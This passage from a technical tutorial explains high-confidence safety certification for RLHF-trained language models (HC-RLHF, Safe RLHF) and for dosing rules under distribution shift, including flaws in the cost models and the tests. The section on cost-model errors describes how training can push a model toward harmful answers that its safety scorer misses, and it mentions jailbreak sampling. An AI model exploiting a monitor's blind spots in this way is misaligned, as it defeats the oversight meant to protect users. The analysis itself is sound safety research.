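where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards mean even odds, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

A single reward mixes goals that can conflict, since refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues therefore had people rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, where a higher cost means a more harmful answer. The language model then learned to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero. They wanted to constrain every possible answer, but used the average because reinforcement learning can't easily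 enforce the stricter version.

Safe RLHF enforces its cap only during training, so it doesn't establish how likely the finished model is to meet the cap. HC-RLHF keeps Safe RLHF's learned reward and cost models, makes the cap stricter during training, and adds a held-out test.

### The constraint during training

During training, HC-RLHF requires

mean(C) + K(δ) × sd(C) ≤ τ.

C is the cost of an answer, the mean and standard deviation come from recently generated answers, and τ is a threshold of zero or less that the user sets. The term K(δ) makes the constraint pessimistic:

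K(δ) = 4 × t(1−δ, B−1) / √B + 2 × t(1−δ, n−1) / √n.

Here B is the number of answers in one training step, n is the number of prompts in the safety set, and t is the multiplier from Student's t bound. The first term allows for the noise in small training batches. The second is the margin of the upcoming safety test, doubled as in the UMass tutorial. Chittepu and colleagues chose the coefficients 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

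The first term is much larger. In the experiments, each of four processors handled 32 answers at a time. If B is the total, 128, then K is about 0.50 at δ = 0.1 with 4,000 safety prompts. Training then has to push the average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold, while the test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a model that satisfies the training constraint should pass easily.

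The algorithm enforces the constraint by raising the weight on cost while the constraint is broken and lowering it while the constraint holds. As a side effect, the standard deviation in the formula penalises unusually low costs as well as unusually high ones. With K at 0.50, an answer whose cost is already two standard deviations below average therefore gains nothing from being less harmful.

### The test on held-out prompts

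The trained model writes a new answer to each prompt in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm then runs the usual safety test on those scores, using the t bound.

This test needs no importance weights, because a language model can answer a stored prompt at any time, and the prompt is the same whichever model answers it. The algorithm listing describes the safety set as pairs of prompts and answers, so a programmer has to make sure the answers come from the new model, since scoring stored answers from an older model would certify the older model.

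The advantage holds only if each record is one prompt with one answer. In a longer conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so recorded conversations with an old model would raise the same problem as the lunch records of an old dosing rule.

The t bound is approximate, which makes HC-RLHF quasi-Seldonian. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version with Hoeffding's inequality, but that inequality requires a known range, and raw cost scores have none. With 4,000 prompts, the t approximation is probably good unless a few answers have extreme costs.

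### Two errors in the paper

The paper's theorem states the usual guarantee, that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the constraint with probability at most δ, and the argument for it is sound. But near the end of the proof, Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the candidate itself meets the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, which doesn't follow. If training always overshot the limit, every candidate would break the constraint, but the algorithm would still return a bad model at most a fraction δ of the time. The theorem doesn't need this conclusion, but a reader who relied on it would believe that training is safe without the test.

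The other error affects the test. The paper defines g as the average cost minus τ, but the algorithm as listed compares the bound on the raw average cost with zero. Suppose the user sets τ = −9 and the model's average cost is −5. Then g is +4, so the model breaks the constraint, yet a test on enough prompts would pass it. The paper allows only thresholds of zero or less, so the error makes the test too lenient whenever τ is not zero. Subtracting τ from each score before computing the bound fixes this, and the published code may already do so.

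### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B). To check the guarantee, they ran the algorithm 30 times on the smallest model, with δ = 0.1, τ = 0 and 1,000 training records drawn by bootstrap resampling. They measured each returned model's average cost on a large held-out set, and none broke the constraint.

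If the trials were independent, no failures in 30 would be consistent with an error rate of up to 9.5%, just under the 10% the guarantee allows. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying reinforcement-learning policies through repeated runs, similarly calculates that about 45 runs without a failure certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. But the 30 trials resampled the same data, so they provide less evidence than 30 fresh data sets would.

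A more serious weakness is that every candidate passed the test, so the algorithm would have had the same perfect record without it. The trials therefore provide evidence about the training but almost no evidence about how often the test passes a bad model. A more direct experiment would take a model whose average cost is slightly above zero and test it on many fresh samples of prompts. A valid test would pass it at most 10% of the time. This requires no retraining, so thousands of trials would be feasible.

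In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained LLaMA3.2-3B on 72,000 samples and kept 4,000 for the safety test. They tried five thresholds, with a single trial each:

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets it | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF meets it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

They acknowledge that one trial per threshold can't establish an error rate. Five successes out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The table does suggest that the pessimistic constraint lowers costs more than Safe RLHF does. They could also have run the safety test on the Safe RLHF models, because the proof holds for a candidate from any source. With τ subtracted correctly, the test would probably have returned NSF at −9 and −12.

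The third comparison asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge answers from the two LLaMA3.2-3B models:

| Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, safety-related prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Helpfulness, 100 test prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 test prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |

The gain in helpfulness is fairly clear. The gain in harmlessness is less so, since two equally harmless models would differ by that much in about 6% of such comparisons. HC-RLHF did better still when the trained reward model was the judge. When both answers counted as safe, it won 70% of comparisons with LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% with Qwen2.5-3B. But training had optimised for that reward model's scores, so these results are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

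### What the cost score leaves out

The certificate covers the average score that the cost model gives. There are three reasons this average can differ from how often people would judge the answers harmful.

One problem is that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't determine where zero lies on the cost scale, because it uses only differences between the costs of answers to the same prompt. If we add five points to every cost, the predicted rankings stay the same, but a language model with an average cost of −3 now has an average of 2 and fails the test. Dai and colleagues addressed this by also asking annotators whether each answer was safe, meaning free of risk in each of 14 categories of harm. They then added terms to the training objective that pushed the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so nothing in their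 objective ties a cost of zero to the line between safe and harmful.

A constraint relative to an old model would avoid the problem. Both models would answer each prompt, the cost model would score both answers, and the test would bound the average difference, so any constant added to the costs for a prompt would cancel. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents a related safety test that gives guarantees on the performance of policies learned from human preferences.

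Averaging also lets very harmless answers offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers have a cost of −12 and the harmful 10% have a cost of +20, the average is −8.8, which satisfies a threshold of −7. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this "safety compensation".

A model can fail much more often on some prompts than on others. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe answer separately for each of ten prompts, using 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks (rewordings meant to get around a model's safeguards) per prompt. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, that probability was at least 54% on seven prompts and at most 21% on the other three. The average lower bound was 52%, which is not representative of either group. Scoring each answer 1 if its cost is above zero and 0 otherwise would at least keep negative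 costs from offsetting positive ones, and would allow the exact binomial bound.

The cost model can also be wrong about individual answers. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the reply said that it takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this harmless reply as unsafe, at 0.80. They also warn that harmful answers without the alarming words can escape notice. Their replacement model, trained on safe/unsafe labels, agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time, but an 8% disagreement rate is large next to a 5% limit on harm. The "certifiable" in their title refers to a theorem that, with a large enough penalty in training, the best solution exceeds the cost limit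 by at most a chosen amount. The theorem isn't a held-out test, and it relies on the same kind of learned score.

### How an error in the cost model changes the claim

Suppose the cost model flags 60% of harmful answers and, by mistake, 1% of harmless ones. If 6% of a language model's answers are harmful, the cost model flags

0.60 × 6% + 0.01 × 94% = 4.54%

of all answers. With a limit of 5% and δ = 5%, this model passes a t test on 4,000 prompts about 40% of the time. On 40,000 prompts it passes almost every time, because more data only make the estimate of the flagged share more precise, and that share really is below 5%.

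Training a language model against a cost model can make the cost model less accurate on the answers the language model gives. Training favours answers that earn a high reward at a low cost, including harmful answers that the cost model misses. If the cost model then flagged only 40% of harmful answers, a language model with a 10% harm rate would have only 4.9% of its answers flagged, including 0.9% that are harmless. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't help, since the cost model makes the same mistakes on new prompts. A separate cost model for the test, trained on different labels, would help to the extent that its mistakes differ.

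Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct the limit instead. They study a language model acting as a judge, but the reasoning applies to any imperfect yes/no scorer. If TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones, a limit α on the true harm rate corresponds to a limit of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

on the flagged share. In the example, this is 1% + 59% × 5% = 3.95%, so the model with 4.54% flagged should fail.

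The user estimates TPR and FPR from answers that people have labelled, so the test must allow for error in those estimates. Feng and colleagues lower the limit by a normal-approximation margin that accounts for variance in the judged answers and in the estimates of TPR and FPR. In the example, suppose people label 1,000 of the new model's answers and find 35 harmful. With 4,000 judged answers and δ = 5%, the model passes only if the flagged share is below about 3.0%, which corresponds to a true harm rate of about 3.3%.

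The human labels alone would do better here. The exact binomial test on 1,000 labelled answers passes a model with up to 38 harmful answers, or 3.8%. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is worth using, and this judge doesn't meet it. A judge that flagged 90% of harmful answers, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, would meet the condition.

They tested the method on answers from Alpaca-7B, the model that Dai and colleagues had started from, with two Llama models as judges. The error rate stayed within the 5% target, and using a reliable judge gave much more power than using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, a rival approach, usually had even more power. It uses the judge to reduce the noise in an estimate, much as the control variate did in the insulin experiment.

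Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control the error rate at any finite sample size, but their theorem adds a term that shrinks only as the sample size grows, so the method is closer to quasi-Seldonian. They concede that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, and they note that any bias in the human labels carries over to the certificate.

### Certifying the judge, or a single prompt

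Two other works from 2026 certify the judge itself. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), the judge is a language model that screens for attacks, and the method searches for the best instructions to give it. It produces N candidate instructions on training data, then uses separate certification data to compute an exact binomial bound on the share of attacks the judge misses with each one. A Bonferroni correction for the N bounds lets the user pick the most useful of the instructions that pass. With 50 candidates, a 5% limit on missed attacks and δ = 5%, a candidate with no misses needs at least 135 attacks in the certification data to pass, compared with 59 if it were the only candidate.

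*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a bound on the judge's error rate that holds at once for every judge that a short code can describe. The user can therefore choose a judge after seeing the data, without a separate set for that choice. The bound loosens as the code gets longer. In effect, a judge that takes b bits to describe gets a share of 2^−b of the error allowance, much as in the argument by Dwork and colleagues about what an analyst can learn from a holdout set. The bound is useful only if the developer can compress the trained part of the judge heavily. Like the certificate for instructions, this one covers the judge's mistakes, not the harm rate of the model it monitors.

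*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) studies the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. Ordinary sampling rarely produces a harmful answer from a well-behaved model, so the exact binomial lower bound is usually zero. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful answers as it writes, which gives a larger lower bound that is still valid. A lower bound can prove that a model breaks a limit but not that it meets one, so the method can't replace the safety test.

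## When deployment differs from the safety data

A certificate applies to a deployed policy only if the policy runs on the same population that the safety records came from, and no calculation on the safety set can check this. HC-RLHF, for instance, assumes that the prompts users send after release come from the same distribution as the held-out prompts.

Suppose a pump's dosing rule causes harm on 2% of days for adults, who account for 80% of the safety data, and on 10% of days for teenagers, who account for the rest, so the overall harm rate is 3.6%. If a safety set of 10,000 days contains 360 harmful ones, the t bound is 3.91% and the rule passes a 4% limit. The manufacturer then sells the pump to more teenagers until the two groups are equal in size, and the harm rate rises to 6%. Neither group's risk has changed, and the certificate is still correct about the old mix of patients. The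 harm rate exceeds the limit once teenagers account for more than 25% of days. More safety data from the old mix would only estimate the 3.6% rate more precisely.

### Reweighting when the new proportions are known

In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, Giguere (2021) calls this kind of change demographic shift. He assumes that the groups' shares change but everything within each group stays the same. The old records are then enough to estimate the new average.

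The correction weights each record by its group's new share divided by its old share. If the new mix is half adult days and half teenage days, an adult day gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a teenage day gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 2% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10% = 6%, the correct rate for the new mix. These weights work like the importance weights for an old policy's records, but they correct for a change in patients instead of a change in doses.

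Many fairness constraints average over only part of the population, such as women, so the weights must use each group's share of that part. If women account for half of adult days and a quarter of teenage days, teenagers' share of women's days rises from 11% to 33% when the two age groups become equal, so their weight is 3 instead of 2.5.

Giguere proves that the weighted scores have the right average, then applies either Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t to them. Hoeffding's margin grows with the range of the weighted scores. For yes/no scores that range is the largest weight, so with equal groups the margin is 2.5 times as wide as before. The t margin depends on the standard deviation of the weighted scores. Both versions treat the old shares as known, and Giguere leaves uncertainty about them to future work.

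### A worst case when they are not

A manufacturer can seldom predict the new proportions exactly but may be able to state a range. Giguere's algorithm then searches the range for the mix with the highest upper bound and compares that bound with the limit. This search needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the highest bound is at least as high as the bound for the true mix. It can be too low only if the bound for the true mix is too low, which happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee depends on the numerical search finding the highest bound.

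Suppose the manufacturer expects teenagers to account for between 10% and 30% of days. The worst mix is 30%, where an adult day has a weight of 0.875 and a teenage day a weight of 1.5. The table shows the upper bounds from 10,000 safety days in the old 80/20 mix, for the rule above and for a safer one, when each sample matches the true rates:

| Harm rate among adults and teenagers | Bound | Old mix | Worst mix in the range |
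|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | Student's t | 3.91% | 4.79% |
| 2% and 10% | Hoeffding | 4.82% | 6.24% |
| 2% and 5% | Student's t | 2.86% | 3.20% |
| 2% and 5% | Hoeffding | 3.82% | 4.74% |

The rule with a 10% rate among teenagers has a true rate of 4.4% in the worst mix, so more data would not help it pass. The rule with a 5% rate passes with the t bound, and would still pass narrowly, at 3.93%, if the range extended to equal groups. With Hoeffding's inequality, the 5% rule passes on the old mix but not over the range, where it would need about 28,000 days of data to pass half the time.

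A separate 4% limit for each group avoids the need to state a range of mixes, because the overall rate always lies between the groups' rates. A rule with a 3% rate among teenagers would typically have 60 harmful days out of their 2,000, which gives an exact binomial bound of about 3.7%, so it would pass for any future mix. But separate limits would reject the rule with a 5% rate, which is acceptable for every mix in the stated range.

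### Results for changing groups

Giguere tested the algorithms on the earlier task of predicting whether a student's average grade would exceed 3.0. The models had to be fair to both sexes, under each of five definitions, even if the mix of races changed after release. He let each group's share vary from a lower limit of 70% of its current value to 30 percentage points above that limit, so a group with a 20% share could range from 14% to 44%. After each algorithm returned a model, he searched the range for the mix that made the model least fair.

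The standard Seldonian algorithms returned no models that were unfair for the old mix, but their models were unfair for the worst new mix well over the allowed 5% of the time. The new algorithms returned no unfair models for either mix, although the Hoeffding version never returned a model at all. The t version consistently returned one once it had enough data. Giguere ran only 25 trials, and seeing no failures in that many is consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%.

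The protection reduced accuracy. The best linear model Giguere could find under the wider constraint was about five percentage points less accurate than the best one that only had to be fair for the old mix, and his algorithms' models were less accurate still. He attributes this further loss to how narrowly the best models satisfy the wider constraint. For one definition of fairness, the best model's g was about −0.0126 under the ordinary constraint and −0.0021 under the wider one. Certifying a margin six times narrower takes roughly 36 times as much data.

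Giguere and his colleagues published the method as Shifty in 2022. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, summarise the claim as a high-confidence guarantee without a loss in performance, given enough training data. That condition matters in practice. In September 2026, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* compared its own method with Shifty on income and criminal-justice records under simulated shifts. At some settings, Shifty returned No Solution Found (NSF) in up to five of ten runs, which the paper excluded from the comparison. The remaining runs show how well Shifty's models perform when it returns one, but they can't show whether its error rate stays within δ, because that rate is calculated over all runs.

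### Shifts that no group explains

Sometimes no single attribute accounts for the change. A new camera, for example, can alter every image a classifier receives. For such cases Giguere limits the total amount of change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero when nothing changes and about 0.22 when an 80/20 mix becomes equal. If the divergence is at most ε, then for any score h

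E_new[h] ≤ E_old[h] + min over c > 0 of (ε + ln E_old[exp(c(h − E_old[h]))]) / c.

The formula requires the whole old distribution, which the user doesn't know. Giguere therefore takes the worst case over all old distributions that are plausible given the safety data, and shows how to compute it efficiently when the scores take a limited number of values.

Few users could say what bound ε on the divergence is reasonable, so he also offers a more intuitive assumption, that no event's probability grows by more than a chosen factor. A factor of 1.2 implies a divergence of at most ln 1.2, or 0.182. The conversion is valid but gives a very loose bound for rare harms. Under the factor assumption, a harm rate of 3.6% can rise only to 4.32%, whereas a divergence of 0.182 would allow it to rise to about 19%. With only the divergence bound, a rule would need a harm rate below about 1 in 6,300 days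 to be sure of staying under 4%. A manufacturer willing to assume the factor should multiply the ordinary upper bound by 1.2.

Giguere found the same pattern with that factor and three definitions of fairness. After the shift, the standard algorithms' guarantees failed and the new algorithms' guarantees held, but the new algorithms were less accurate and needed more data.

### An environment that changes over time

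A gradual trend can also invalidate a certificate, even when the safety data are recent. Suppose a rule's harm rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, from 2.0% to 3.8% over the ten months of the safety data. The average is 2.9%, and the t bound on 10,000 days is about 3.2%, so the rule passes a 4% limit. If the rise continues, the rate reaches 4.2% in the second month after release. A random split doesn't reveal the trend, because it spreads each month's data evenly across the candidate and safety sets.

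The manufacturer could run the test on only the latest two months of data. Their average is 3.7%, and on 2,000 days the t bound is about 4.4%, so the algorithm returns NSF. Discarding old records makes the bound more relevant but wider, and the bound still applies only to past conditions.

In 2020, Yash Chandak and colleagues proposed an algorithm that estimates a policy's performance in each past period, fits a trend to the estimates and tests the forecast of future performance. It computes the confidence interval with a form of the bootstrap designed for noise that varies between periods. Forecasts are less precise than averages. With ten equally sized months and a straight-line trend, the margin for the next month is about 2.2 times as wide as the margin for the ten-month average, so the same precision takes nearly five times as much data. The method assumes that the environment changes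 smoothly, so a sudden change, such as a switch to a faster-acting insulin, would break the guarantee.

After release, the manufacturer has records from the new rule itself, so it can test the latest ones without importance weights. These tests can show that the rule no longer meets the limit, but only after it has harmed some patients.

### Environments missing from the data

A policy may also meet patients, buildings or factories that its records don't cover. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) reports that agents can fail dangerously in new environments even after performing perfectly in training. The new environments came from the same distribution as the training ones, so the failures came from training in too few environments rather than from distribution shift.

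A safety test can give a misleading result in the same way when its many records come from few environments. Suppose a rule causes harm on 2% of days for nine patients in ten and on 30% of days for the tenth. The average is 4.8%, above a 4% limit. If a safety set holds 1,000 days from each of ten patients, there is a 35% chance that it includes no patient with the 30% rate. The test then finds a harm rate of about 2% in 10,000 days and passes the rule if its bound treats those days as independent, which days from the same patient are not.

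James Kostas and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by testing on held-out environments instead of held-out records. The algorithm trains on some environments and scores the candidate policy in others drawn from the same distribution. Each environment counts as one observation. In the example, a patient's score is the share of harmful days. If all ten patients have scores of about 2%, Gaffke's bound is about 27%, so the algorithm correctly returns NSF. More days per patient would barely change the bound, because the uncertainty comes from having only ten patients. The guarantee covers only environments from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so a test on patients from one clinic doesn't certify a rule for another.

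Records in the safety data may also be wrong. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) shows that some of these methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records.

### Averages and rare severe outcomes

Even when deployment matches the safety data exactly, a limit on an average allows very different distributions of harm. A rule that causes $4 of medical costs every day has the same mean daily cost as one that causes a $4,000 emergency on one day in 1,000 and otherwise costs nothing, so both satisfy a limit of $5 on the mean. But a patient who uses the second rule for a year has a 31% chance of at least one emergency.

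The simplest remedy is to cap the rate of severe outcomes, such as days that cost more than $1,000, and test the cap with the exact binomial bound. To protect individuals, the manufacturer can score patients instead of days, giving a 1 to any patient whose own harm rate is above the limit and a 0 to the rest. If 59 held-out patients all score 0, and each has a record long enough to score reliably, the share of patients above the limit is below 5% with 95% confidence.

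A threshold doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, by averaging only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of days. Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published high-confidence bounds on CVaR in 2019, and Giguere suggests adding such bounds to his interface. They can be derived from the band behind Anderson's bound, which limits the whole curve of scores and therefore the average of the worst 5%.

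Tail constraints need much more data than constraints on a mean. In the earlier example of 1,000 safety days at zero cost and a maximum of $10,000, Anderson's method moves 3.85% of days to the maximum, which gives a bound of $385 on the mean. Those days make up most of the worst 5%, so the bound on the average cost of the worst 5% is $7,700. No valid method could certify less than about $600 for the worst 5% from this sample, compared with about $30 for the mean.

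A test could also limit variance, since a policy with a good average can still be erratic. Giguere notes that his interface can't represent variance in its usual form, because that form is an average that depends on another average. A user could write it as E[h²] − (E[h])², which needs only two ordinary averages, though they have to share δ. In 2021 Chandak and colleagues showed how to use an old policy's records to derive high-confidence bounds on the variance of a new policy's results. Low variance doesn't rule out disasters, however. A $10 million injury on one day in a billion adds only $0.01 to the mean daily cost, and the standard deviation of about $316 doesn't indicate the injury's size.
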